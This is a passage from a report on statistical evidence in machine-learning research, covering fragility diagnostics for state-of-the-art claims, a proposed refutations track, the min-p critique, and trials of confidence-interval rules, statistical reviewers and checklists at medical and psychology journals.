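YongKyung Oh of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues for the first policy in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, presented at ICML in 2026. Oh searched the abstracts of papers that six conferences accepted in 2025 and found the phrase "state of the art" in 20% to 41% of them, depending on the conference. The search also counted papers that only mention other people's state-of-the-art methods and missed those that claim "the best performance" instead.

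Many of these claims rest on an average over several tasks or datasets. Oh thinks that readers expect more than a higher average from a state-of-the-art model, and turns those expectations into three diagnostics for comparing two models:

- effect size, which is the average difference across tasks divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and should exceed 0.2
- win rate, which is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins, and should exceed 60%
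- breakdown point, which is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the ranking, and should exceed 20%

Suppose model A beats model B on four of ten tasks, by 12, 2, 1 and 1 points, and loses the other six by 1 point each. A's average is 1 point higher, and the effect size is 0.25, which is enough to pass the effect-size test. But A wins only 40% of the tasks, and removing the task with the 12-point lead puts B ahead, so A fails the other two tests.

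Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three. He applied this definition to every pair among the top 20 models on ten leaderboards (14 models for time series). The last column shows how often the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard significance test, found a difference across tasks at the 5% level.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Failed at least one diagnostic | Failed on breakdown point | Significant difference |
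|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 39% | 35% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 36% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 32% | 9% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 41% | 64% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 47% | 36% |
| TabArena (tables, two classes) | 30 | 61% | 59% | 44% |
| TabArena (tables, more classes) | 8 | 59% | 52% | 7% |
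| TabArena (tables, numerical predictions) | 13 | 58% | 55% | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, absolute error) | 72 | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, squared error) | 72 | 75% | 75% | 65% |

Overall, 52% of the 1,702 pairs were fragile, with a range of 39% to 75% across leaderboards. The results cover only seven distinct leaderboards, because Oh split TabArena into three and scored TSFM-Bench in two ways. The pairs include lower-ranked models, such as the 19th against the 20th, so the overall figure probably understates how fragile comparisons at the top are. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 53% of pairs were fragile among the top ten models, but only 20% among the top 60.

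### What the three diagnostics measure

Counting a pair as fragile if it failed any one of three thresholds did little to inflate the total. The overall rate was at most 11 percentage points above the rate for the most commonly failed diagnostic. On MMLU, 39% of pairs were fragile, whereas 67% would have been if the three kinds of failure had been independent.

The diagnostics overlap because they measure similar things. If the differences between two models follow a bell curve, a win rate of 60% corresponds to an effect size of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% to an effect size of 0.35. So the breakdown point is the strictest of the three, although Oh describes all the thresholds as lenient. Relaxing the win rate to 50% left the fragile share between 35% and 75%, which is not surprising if the breakdown point causes most of the failures. (Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% under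 the most lenient thresholds. This can't be right, since four leaderboards are below 50% even under the default ones.)

None of the diagnostics measures sampling error. They treat every task score as exact, whether it comes from 50 test items or 50,000. They also ignore how much evidence the number of tasks provides. If the tasks are a random sample, chance alone would produce an effect size of 0.35 or more in either direction about 1% of the time with 57 tasks, but more than a third of the time with eight. On the speech leaderboard, 54% of pairs passed all three diagnostics, but only 9% differed significantly. On time series scored by squared error, only 25% passed, but 65% differed significantly.

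A 60% win-rate threshold is especially easy to pass by luck on a benchmark with few tasks. If two models are equally good and each task is a coin toss, one of them will pass the threshold 73% of the time with eight tasks, by winning at least five, but only about 11% of the time with 57 tasks.

Oh argues that adding tasks does not make rankings more stable, because the share of fragile leads on MMLU rose from 30% with seven subjects to 39% with all 57. But the two percentages come from tests of different difficulty, because the threshold for the breakdown point changes with the number of tasks. With seven subjects, a lead counts as fragile only if removing a single subject reverses it, whereas with 57 it counts as fragile if removing the winner's 11 best subjects does.

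### What a rule on wording would require

Oh does not want authors to have to pass any test, including these. If a paper shows only a higher average, its authors should write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report the win rate and effect size. Reviewers would check whether the wording matches the evidence, and the submission checklist would ask authors how robust their conclusions are. The proposal requires no new experiments, and readers can calculate all three diagnostics from a table of per-task scores.

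The weak point is enforcement. NeurIPS already has a checklist item on whether the abstract's claims match the paper, yet 25% of its abstracts in 2021 and 28% in 2025 mentioned the state of the art. Oh also concedes that readers may come to understand "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority. The study examined leaderboards, so it does not show how often papers overstate their results.

A rule on wording cannot fully replace a rule on uncertainty. The diagnostics do not apply to a paper with a single test set, such as the photographs Steinbach and colleagues used. To judge whether such a paper can fairly say "outperforms", a reviewer needs the size of the test set and preferably the standard error of the difference. When a paper covers several tasks, the two rules complement each other, because the standard error shows whether A's average lead would hold on new questions of the same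 kinds, and the win rate shows whether the lead comes from one or two tasks.

### A track for refutations

The second policy deals with flaws that reviewers miss. In *Position* (2025), the argument for a refutations track mentioned at the start, Rylan Schaeffer and 13 colleagues write that a large conference can do little about a flawed paper after accepting it. It has no editorial board that can remove the paper and no procedure for attaching a correction, and nobody can compel the authors to withdraw it. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competing method, but reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a publication about it.

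NeurIPS's response to fake references in its 2025 papers suggests that even easily checked errors are hard to deal with. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported that a detection company had found them in 51 accepted papers. Jessica Hullman's *Machine learning research is not serious research* says the conference's board replied that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper and that working out the implications would take much more effort. Hullman thought it hardly mattered whether the authors corrected or retracted those papers, but that NeurIPS should have made clear it would not tolerate more.

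Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own standards. Submissions would have to be rigorous and constructive, and would have to address a central claim of an influential paper. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the track could attract petty attacks and that refutations can be wrong. For example, one group announced that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

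The proposal's examples include two papers that won awards at ICML. Critics of the 2022 winner, on protecting private data, reported that its method was no better than a simple baseline and that its proof assumed more than it proved. The critic of the 2023 winner, Francesco Orabona, claimed that its main idea was eight years old. Orabona is one of the proposal's 14 authors, and several other examples also come from its authors' own disputes, so the examples are not a neutral sample. They still show the limits of a rule on uncertainty. Better statistics might have exposed the weak comparison with the baseline, but error bars would not have revealed the reported flaw in the proof or the older work.

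### The min-p paper as a test case

The proposal came with a sample refutation of the min-p paper described earlier. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch re-examined the original paper's evidence that min-p produces better text than older methods of choosing the next word. The original paper reported that human judges gave min-p significantly higher scores than a rival method called top-p, so it would have met a rule requiring error bars or a test for that experiment.

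The critics found that the paper had left out the human scores for a second rival, a third of the total. They also found that the test had pooled all the settings, including one where top-p was badly configured, although the paper claimed an advantage "across all settings". They then ran 12 separate comparisons, covering two rivals, three temperatures, and scores for quality and diversity. Five favoured min-p at the 5% level, and one still did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

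Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch conclude that min-p did not outperform its rivals, which overstates what these 12 tests show. Min-p had the higher average in all 12. The comparisons share judges, so they are not independent, but missing a strict threshold in 11 of them doesn't show that the methods are equal. The omitted scores and the uneven tuning are stronger objections. In one experiment, the original team tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for the simplest method. When the critics gave each method the same number of settings on a mathematics benchmark, min-p's advantage mostly disappeared. Their benchmark runs took about 6,000 processor-hours, or $12,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

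A submission rule could have caught one of the faults. The paper reported that a language model judge preferred min-p's output 52.01% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and gave no uncertainty estimate. Distinguishing 52% from 50% at the 5% level takes about 2,400 independent comparisons. A reviewer who knew the number of comparisons could have checked in a minute whether there were enough. But the rule would not have revealed that the team had an unreported second score for min-p, a lower 50.14%. It also would not have led anyone to check the claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which impressed three of the four reviewers and which the authors later withdrew.

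### What corrections miss

Corrections arrive late and reach few readers. When Agarwal and colleagues showed how unreliable comparisons in reinforcement learning were, some of the papers they examined were six years old. If a rule had required papers to report the score of every run, readers would have had the evidence when each paper was published. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a well-known paper on manipulated images whose published critique has only 2% as many citations.

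Few papers will ever attract a critic, as the closest existing scheme, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, shows. Joelle Pineau started it in 2018 to encourage researchers to repeat published work. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track, a step that the conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. A study must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a committee then checks that it fits the track. Studies in the track do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The track accepts confirmations as well as failures, and NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, calls a careful failure to reproduce a result "a genuine contribution to the literature".

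Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to appear in Sydney on 10 December. They include two pairs in which each pair examines the same original work. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so at this rate well under 1% of papers would receive a published check. The 16 include the min-p critique, which won an award about 18 months after its release. The track covers only work published since 2025, so it would exclude a new study like that of Agarwal and colleagues, which examined several years of older papers.

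An uncertainty rule applies to every paper at publication, including the thousands that nobody will try to repeat. It also makes corrections easier. Critics of min-p could rerun the tests because the original team had published its human evaluation scores, but anyone who doubts an average reported alone has to start by repeating the experiment.

### How authors would adapt to a rule

In the 2026 paper on automated reviewing discussed earlier, Hullman warns that any sign of quality a machine can detect will become a target. The argument comes from economics. If an employer cannot observe what it cares about and rewards something measurable instead, workers sensibly shift their effort to what is rewarded. Researchers would do the same, for example by spending less time finding the right thing to measure. Hullman expects this even when people make the final decision, because busy reviewers rely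 too much on whatever a system flags.

The benefit may be small. In Hullman's model of psychology studies, reviewers who know whether a result is significant judge its strength relative to the noise with 84% accuracy, compared with 79% otherwise. The model assumes that authors do not adapt, so gaming by authors could eliminate the 5-point gain.

Hullman does not discuss error bars, but they are easy to game. The table uses figures from the earlier examples, except for the last row, which assumes normally distributed scores.

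| What an author could do | Effect on the error bar | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Print a standard error where others print a 95% interval | About a third as long, with five runs | One agreed measure, with a label |
| Vary only the seed of a stable classifier | About a third of the correct length | An interval from the test items as well |
| Count ten answers to one question as ten questions | Half as long | A file of item-by-item results |
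| Train with ten seeds and report the best five | More than a third shorter | The score of every run, including discarded ones |

The last trick is the most harmful because it also raises the average, by about 0.74 standard deviations. The paper would look both better and more precise than an honest one. Oh's diagnostics have the same weakness, because an author whose method wins on six of 12 datasets can leave out four of the losses and report a win rate of 75%.

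If authors had to report the underlying numbers, they would gain much less from choosing a flattering formula, because readers could calculate a different interval. The conference could also fix the seeds, for example as 1 to 5, so that authors could not pick lucky ones afterwards, though they could still tune their method to those five. It could also check a random sample of accepted papers by asking for the training logs, which are harder to fake than a table and take no computing power to inspect. If 10% of accepted papers had undisclosed runs, a sample of 50 would include five of them on average.

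The most useful safeguard may be to give authors less reason to cheat. If reviewers reject papers with wide intervals, authors will find ways to report narrow ones. An honest author loses much less by reporting a wide interval when reviewers only ask for a narrower claim.

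## Medical journals, with required intervals, statistical reviewers and checklists

Medical journals began to require confidence intervals in the 1980s. Many have since added statistical reviewers or asked authors to complete checklists, and researchers have tested both measures in randomised trials. Machine-learning conferences do not appear to have run a comparable trial of any statistical rule, so medicine offers the best available evidence on what such rules achieve.

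### The campaign for confidence intervals

In 1977 only 4% of the papers in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) that used statistics gave a confidence interval. Authors mostly reported whether a difference was significant, often with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the treatments were equally good. In 1986 two statisticians, Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman, argued in the BMJ that intervals would serve doctors better, because doctors usually want to know how large an effect is. In one of their examples, 80 patients received each of two treatments, and the share who improved was 20 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A p-value would show only that chance was an unlikely explanation, while the 95% interval, from 6 to 34 points, also shows that the benefit could be modest or very large.

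The BMJ, *The Lancet* and several other journals soon told authors that they expected intervals. In 1988 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asked for "appropriate indicators of measurement error or uncertainty (such as confidence intervals)", but only "when possible". More than 500 journals came to use the committee's instructions for authors. One obstacle was that most statistics textbooks did not explain how to calculate intervals. Gardner and Altman therefore published a textbook that came with software, as Fidler (2006) recounts in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*

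By 1994 the share of BMJ papers with intervals had risen from 4% to 62%, according to a count by J. Seldrup. More than a third of the papers with statistics still lacked intervals, which the journal had been asking for since the 1980s. The policy may not explain all of the increase. At the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which had no such rule, the share roughly doubled between 1980 and 1990, to 70%.

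Progress was much slower in some other fields. Only one of 370 papers in the *American Journal of Physiology* in 1996 gave a confidence interval. In 1993, Altman read the instructions for authors of 135 leading medical journals and found that 19 mentioned confidence intervals. About half referred to the international committee's requirements, so an author had to look up a second document to find the sentence about uncertainty. But the campaign eventually succeeded among the most prominent journals. Fidler reports that about 85% of the articles in ten leading medical journals gave intervals in 2003.

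A few critics thought this was a mistake. One objected that the patients in a clinical trial are not a random sample of all patients, so a calculation that assumes random sampling is of little use for predicting how the treatment will work elsewhere. Altman accepted that the objection had a rational basis but thought the critic went much too far in concluding that intervals were hardly ever useful. The same objection applies to machine learning benchmarks, because their questions are rarely drawn at random from a larger set.

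### Whether authors used the intervals they printed

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman set the strictest policies. As an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in the mid-1980s, he told authors revising their papers to remove all references to hypothesis tests and statistical significance. Later, as editor of *Epidemiology*, he told prospective authors that the journal did not publish significance tests.

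Fidler, Thomason and colleagues (2004) measured the effects in *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think*, using 594 articles published in the public health journal between 1982 and 2000 and 110 from *Epidemiology*. At the public health journal, the share of articles that relied only on p-values fell from 63% to 5%, while the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Most of this change happened between 1982 and 1986, so Rothman's letters were probably a major cause, although intervals were also becoming more common across the field. At *Epidemiology*, more than 90% of the articles in 2000 had intervals and none had a p-value.

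But very few authors referred to the intervals in discussing their results. Suppose a study finds that exposure to a chemical multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.9. An author who prints the interval and then ignores it may write that the chemical had no effect, although the data are compatible with nearly triple the risk. Fidler and colleagues concluded that editorial policy alone cannot reform statistical practice, and that researchers also need guidance on interpreting intervals.

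Other researchers suggested a kinder explanation, that authors often give a separate interval for each group's average. Such intervals do not directly compare the groups, so it may be sensible to treat them as descriptive and base conclusions on something else. This is more convincing for psychology experiments than for public health, where papers often report an interval for a relative risk, which is already a comparison. But separate intervals can be misused. Altman refereed 100 papers for the BMJ, not counting randomised trials, and found that 8 of the 59 with confidence intervals used them inappropriately. In Altman's view, the most obvious misuse is to give one interval per group and then check whether they overlap. Steinbach and colleagues did this with AlterNet because they lacked the paired results.

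An interval may help readers even when authors neglect it. Fidler describes an experiment in which ecology students looked at a non-significant result from a small study with a sizeable effect. When the result was presented as a significance test, 24 of 55 students wrongly took it as evidence of no effect, compared with 10 of 55 when it was presented with a confidence interval. But in a second group of experiments, with 180 psychology and ecology students, only 22% chose the correct description of an interval from a list, and 73% wrongly believed that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval from the same data. A conference that required intervals could therefore expect some readers to draw better conclusions, but should not assume that they would understand the intervals.

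### Trials of statistical reviewers

If authors report statistics badly despite a journal's policy, an editor can ask a statistician to review the paper. This is a more expensive alternative to the reviewer training that Steinbach and colleagues proposed. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of statistical review at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal in Barcelona.

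The journal normally sent each paper to two clinical reviewers. The team randomly assigned 129 papers to four groups. The first went through the usual process, the second also had a statistical reviewer, the third had clinical reviewers who were given a reporting guideline and a suggestion to use it, and the fourth had both additions. Two people who did not know which group each paper was in then scored 115 of the papers before and after review. They rated 36 items from one to five points each, for a total of 36 to 180. The average score at submission was 84.5.

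Papers improved by about 4.6 points without a statistical reviewer and by about 10.1 points with one, a difference of 5.5 points (reported 95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a guideline to the reviewers added only 0.9 points (reported interval −0.3 to 2.1).

These intervals look too narrow. The paper gives the standard deviation of the improvements as 6.4 points, and 55 papers had a statistical reviewer while 60 did not. The standard error of the difference should therefore be

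6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 1.2 points,

which is the margin that the paper prints as a 95% interval. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 3.1 to 7.9 for the statistical reviewer and from −1.5 to 3.3 for the guideline. The main conclusion survives, since 3.1 is still well above zero. A reader can find the discrepancy because the paper also gives the standard deviation and the number of papers in each group, so a rule that requires the underlying numbers is useful even when authors supply an interval.

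An improvement of 5.5 points equals one extra point on five or six of the 36 items. The largest gains were in study design, clear reporting and the description of quantitative methods. The use of confidence intervals was one of the weakest items at submission, averaging 1.9 out of 5, and was not among the ten items that improved significantly. The statisticians evidently improved the papers, but a conference that wanted more intervals would have to ask its reviewers specifically to request them.

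The trial also cannot separate the statistician's expertise from the effect of having a third reviewer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a review of such experiments, combined this trial with an earlier one of statistical reviewers. Across the two trials' 105 papers, the statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.98. That is a moderate effect, but the same team ran both trials at the same journal.

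Cobo, Cortés and colleagues combined statistical review with reporting guidelines in their next trial, described in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011). A senior statistician compared each paper with the relevant guideline and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. One request was for 95% intervals around the main proportions, with a reminder that a small sample might require an exact method. The journal sent authors these additional reviews for 51 papers, while another 41 papers were meant to receive only the conventional reviews.

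Overall quality, on a scale of one to five, improved by 0.25 points more with the additional review. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54, so the trial did not clearly establish a benefit. Four papers in the conventional group had received the additional review by mistake. When the team grouped papers by the reviews they received, the difference was 0.33 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.63. This analysis is weaker evidence because it partly abandons the random assignment. Of the 51 papers with an additional review, 22 improved, compared with 8 of the other 41.

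Authors followed the requests based on guidelines less closely than the conventional reviewers' requests. Cobo and colleagues suggest that authors find it hard to meet high methodological standards so late in their research. An author who never planned the sample size can't supply the calculation afterwards. A rule therefore has more effect if authors know about it before they start their experiments.

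Merely prompting reviewers has had little effect in trials. Suggesting a guideline to reviewers made little difference in the 2007 trial, although the journal did not ask whether they had used it. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) describes two larger trials, with 421 papers in total, in which journals asked reviewers to check whether authors had adequately reported specific items. The published articles were no more complete than those reviewed in the usual way. MICCAI's question to reviewers about confidence intervals was a similar prompt.

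### How many journals use statistical reviewers

Hardwicke and Goodman (2020) contacted 364 leading biomedical journals for *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* and received usable answers from 107.

| Share of articles with statistical review | Journals |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 36 (34%) |
| Between 10% and 50% | 36 (34%) |
| Between 50% and 99% | 10 (9%) |
| All | 25 (23%) |

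In a similar survey in 1998, 33% of 114 journals sent every research paper to a statistician. The apparent decline to 23% could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase, despite two decades of growing concern about poor statistics. The true share is probably lower than 23%, because journals that use statisticians may have been more likely to answer, and less prominent journals can seldom afford to pay statisticians.

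Hardwicke and Goodman put more detailed questions to the 71 journals that had statisticians review more than a tenth of their articles. Editors at 73% of these journals reported that statistical review led to an important change at least half of the time. About a quarter reported no delay, and another quarter reported a delay of more than two weeks. Slightly more than half paid their statistical reviewers. Hardwicke and Goodman explain that payment is often necessary because statisticians are in demand and are not reviewing for their own discipline.

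Errors that reviewers find are also not always corrected. Hardwicke and Goodman cite a study of an emergency medicine journal where many errors flagged by statistical reviewers still appeared in the published articles. Sometimes the editors had not passed on the comment. In other cases, the authors ignored it, argued against it or said they had fixed a problem when they had not, and no editor followed up. The journal later changed its procedures. Such failures may be why most of the 71 journals usually show the statistician the revised paper.

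*Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* (2026), a summary of a workshop for potential reviewers, reports that too few statisticians are willing or able to review for medical journals and that beginners lack training.

### Checklists that journals request and checklists they enforce

The best-known medical checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. It lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how precise the estimated effect is. *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, a 2013 editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, cites a systematic review that found trial reports were more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT. The editorial adds that reporting was still inadequate overall and that not all journals endorsed or enforced the guidelines.

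Journals that endorse a checklist may also have more careful editors or attract better authors, so comparing them with other journals can't show how much the checklist contributed. Evidence on other guidelines is mixed. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* (2024) mentions one study in which abstracts in five leading medical journals became more complete over the period when a CONSORT extension for abstracts appeared, and a systematic review of nine other guidelines that reached no clear conclusion about endorsement.

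A journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline often had little effect in practice. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a 2012 survey of health journals, found 41 sets of instructions for reviewers, and 46% of them mentioned a reporting guideline. The rest gave reviewers no reason to check whether a manuscript followed one.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence about what happens when a journal insists on a completed form. The trial, at the journal *PLOS ONE*, tested a checklist for ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting experiments on animals. Between March and June 2015, the journal randomly assigned 1,689 submissions either to its normal process or to a group whose authors had to complete the checklist, giving the page where their paper dealt with each item. Neither the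 authors nor the reviewers knew that a trial was under way.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors checked each against 38 ARRIVE items. No paper in either group met all of them. The typical paper met 37% of the relevant items in the normal group and 39.5% in the checklist group. After correction for the number of tests, only the description of how the animals were kept had improved significantly, from 52% to 74%. Another item calls for a measure of precision with each result, such as a standard error or a confidence interval. Most papers already met it, 79% without the checklist and 81% with it. The difference of 2.4 points has a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.2 points.

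Hair and colleagues conclude that such a policy has little or no effect, and "little" seems more accurate than "no". The share of papers that met an item was higher in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 items and lower for only six, mostly by a few points. The team had designed the trial to detect large changes in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so the trial could easily have missed real gains of five points. Papers in the checklist group also typically spent nine days in the editorial office instead of six, partly because the time included waiting for authors to send the form.

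A checklist at the *Nature* journals had better results. From May 2013, authors in the life sciences had to complete it while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) evaluated its effect on the reporting of four details that help readers judge the risk of bias in an animal experiment: whether the researchers assigned animals at random, whether the people measuring the outcomes knew which treatment each animal had received, how the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they excluded any animals. A paper could meet a criterion by stating that the researchers had not taken the precaution. The *PLOS ONE* trial assessed the same four details, so the results can be compared.

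| | *PLOS ONE* | *Nature* journals |
|---|---|---|
| When authors completed the checklist | At submission | During revision |
| Kind of evidence | Randomised trial | Papers before and after the change |
| Reported all four details without the checklist | 5 of 340 | 0 of 203 |
| Reported all four details with the checklist | 3 of 332 | 31 of 181 |
| Similar papers in other journals | Not needed | 1 of 164 before, 1 of 189 after |

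The comparison papers make it unlikely that a general trend explains the rise at the *Nature* journals. Each of the four details also became more common individually, but about five in six papers still omitted at least one. The change was not randomly assigned, so other steps the journals took at the same time could have contributed. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017) compared *Nature* with *Cell* and found that neither journal reported some details, such as the sex of the animals, significantly more often.

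The most plausible reason for the different results is that ignoring the checklist had different consequences. At *PLOS ONE*, nobody compared the answers with the paper, so a paper could go to review even if its author had written "page 6" beside an item that page 6 did not mention. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 had no completed checklist. At the *Nature* journals, authors completed the form after editors had shown interest in the paper and were about to read it again, so they had a strong reason to comply and a chance to add missing information. The *Nature* checklist was also much shorter, with ten items. The evaluators did not see the completed forms, so they could not measure how much each of these differences mattered.

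Other evidence suggests that authors' checklist answers are unreliable when nobody verifies them. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) examined 250 studies from 2018. Eighteen reported following the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close to full compliance. Three of these 18 included a completed checklist, and the answers did not always match the paper.

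A rule for statistics can fail in the same way. The American Physiological Society updated its instructions for authors in 2016 and 2018 to require or strongly recommend several reporting practices. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* then audited 580 papers published in 2019 and 2020 in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, one of the society's journals. Of these papers, 23% included a measure of variability without stating which measure it was.

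### What a conference could copy

In the medical policies that worked best, someone read each paper and could hold it back until the authors responded. Rothman wrote to authors during revision, and the *Nature* journals asked for their checklist at the same stage. A conference has no full revision round, but it has a few weeks between acceptance and the final version. It could accept papers on condition that authors add any missing uncertainty parameters in that time, and exclude a paper from the proceedings if they don't. Authors would then have as strong a reason to comply as they do at a journal.

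This would work only for numbers that authors already have, such as the size of the test set or the standard deviation of three completed runs. Reviewers would also have decided before seeing these numbers, so a paper whose main result was well within the noise would already have been accepted. The organisers would then also have to ask for a narrower claim.

Statistical reviewers are harder to copy. In the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, the statistician took an average of 28 minutes to read a paper and 41 minutes to write the review. At that rate, reviewing all 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 would take about 35,000 hours. The work would have to be done within a few weeks, and medical journals already have trouble finding enough statisticians to review papers. Reviewing only as many papers as NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take about 6,100 hours. Checking only the main results table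 in that number of papers might take ten minutes per paper, or about 900 hours in total, which a conference could divide among a few dozen paid assistants.

The assistants would not have to be senior statisticians. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) tested a tool based on CONSORT on reports of 120 clinical trials. Early-career researchers who were trained and used the tool detected inadequate reporting better than the journals' usual review process did. The study did not measure whether the papers improved as a result. Many reviewers at machine learning conferences are doctoral students, and a student who can train a model can learn to tell a standard deviation across seeds from a standard error across test items.

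A journal such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which has no common deadline, could copy the medical policies more directly.

Large conferences could test a rule much more precisely than medical journals can. Cobo and colleagues had about 100 papers in each of their trials because *Medicina Clínica* received only about 330 a year. NeurIPS could randomly select 2,000 submissions, tell half of the authors that someone will check their uncertainty parameters, and later count how many papers in each half report them. If half of the papers would have reported them anyway, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56%. The trial would use less than 7% of one year's submissions.

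## Psychology journals that promoted intervals or banned significance tests

Psychologists began criticising significance tests earlier than doctors did, but changed their journals less. Fidler reports that 98% of the empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals still used these tests in 2003. Three journals tried to change this. *Memory & Cognition* asked for error bars instead of tests, *Psychological Science* recommended confidence intervals, and *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned both tests and intervals.

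### Error bars at *Memory & Cognition*

Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, strongly encouraged authors to present results in charts with error bars and to avoid significance tests. If an experiment measures how many words people recall after one, five and ten minutes, such a chart shows how fast they forget and how precise the measurements are, while a test result shows only that the averages probably differ.

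Many authors did not know how to draw the right error bars for experiments in which the same people take part in every condition, as is common in memory research. In 1994, Loftus and Masson described a method for these experiments and pointed out that most social science textbooks covered intervals only for comparisons between separate groups. Suppose five people recall 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 words in a quiet room, and 9, 12, 15, 20 and 24 in a noisy one. The averages are 18 and 16, and the ordinary 95% intervals are about plus or minus 7.9 and 7.5 words. These intervals overlap almost entirely because some people have much better memories than others, yet everyone recalled one to three fewer words in the noisy room. The Loftus-Masson interval leaves out the differences between people and is only plus or minus 0.6 words around each average. A paired comparison of two models on the same questions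 uses the same idea.

Morrison and Weaver, in *Exactly how many p values is a picture worth?*, agreed that such charts were useful but wanted them to supplement tests, not replace them. They argued that no single standard error is right for every comparison in an experiment that combines several factors. If the five people also repeated the experiment after memory training, the right bars for comparing the rooms might be wrong for judging the training. A machine-learning paper with several models and several benchmarks has a similar problem, so its authors should state which comparison each bar is for.

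Finch, Cumming and colleagues evaluated Loftus's policy in 2004, using 696 articles from before, during and after the editorship. The share of articles with error bars in their figures rose to 47% under Loftus and then declined. Authors rarely used the bars to interpret their results, and nearly all still reported significance tests. The team also examined 309 articles in other psychology journals and found little sign of Loftus's influence beyond the papers Loftus had accepted. In an email survey, some of those authors supported the policy, but many remained attached to traditional methods. The editors who followed Loftus went back to significance tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05*.

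Fidler also mentions similar attempts by Philip Kendall at the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* and Bruce Thompson at *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, and concludes that such changes were generally limited, did not last and rarely spread to other journals. One likely reason is that researchers submit to more than one journal. A psychologist who dropped significance tests for *Memory & Cognition* would probably have had to put them back for the next journal. Rothman's policy in public health lasted longer, but Rothman made firmer demands, and other medical journals were asking for intervals at the same time. In machine learning, a rule at NeurIPS alone might have the same weakness as Loftus's policy, since many authors send a rejected paper to ICML or ICLR next.

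### The "new statistics" at *Psychological Science*

In January 2014 *Psychological Science*, then edited by Eric Eich, began to recommend effect sizes, confidence intervals and meta-analysis (combining the results of several studies). It called these the "new statistics" and said the aim was "to avoid problems associated with null-hypothesis significance testing". The guidelines referred authors to a tutorial by the psychologist Geoff Cumming. The journal did not require intervals, but it did require authors to tick boxes confirming that they had reported any excluded data, all their measures and how they chose the sample size. Authors could also earn badges for sharing data and materials.

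*The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) compared empirical articles published from 2013 to 2015 in *Psychological Science* with those in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. The comparison journal kept the same editor and instructions throughout, and referred authors to the American Psychological Association's manual, which encourages intervals. The table's last column gives the change at *Psychological Science* minus the change at the comparison journal.

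| Share of articles that | *Psychological Science*, 2013 to 2015 | Comparison journal, 2013 to 2015 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at least one confidence interval | 28% to 70% | 26% to 52% | +16 points |
| Explain the sample size | 5% to 43% | 7% to 48% | −3 points |
| State rules for excluding data | 12% to 65% | 32% to 46% | +39 points |
| State how to obtain the data | 3% to 39% | 1% to 2% | +35 points |
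| Report a p-value | 99% to 96% | 100% to 100% | −3 points |

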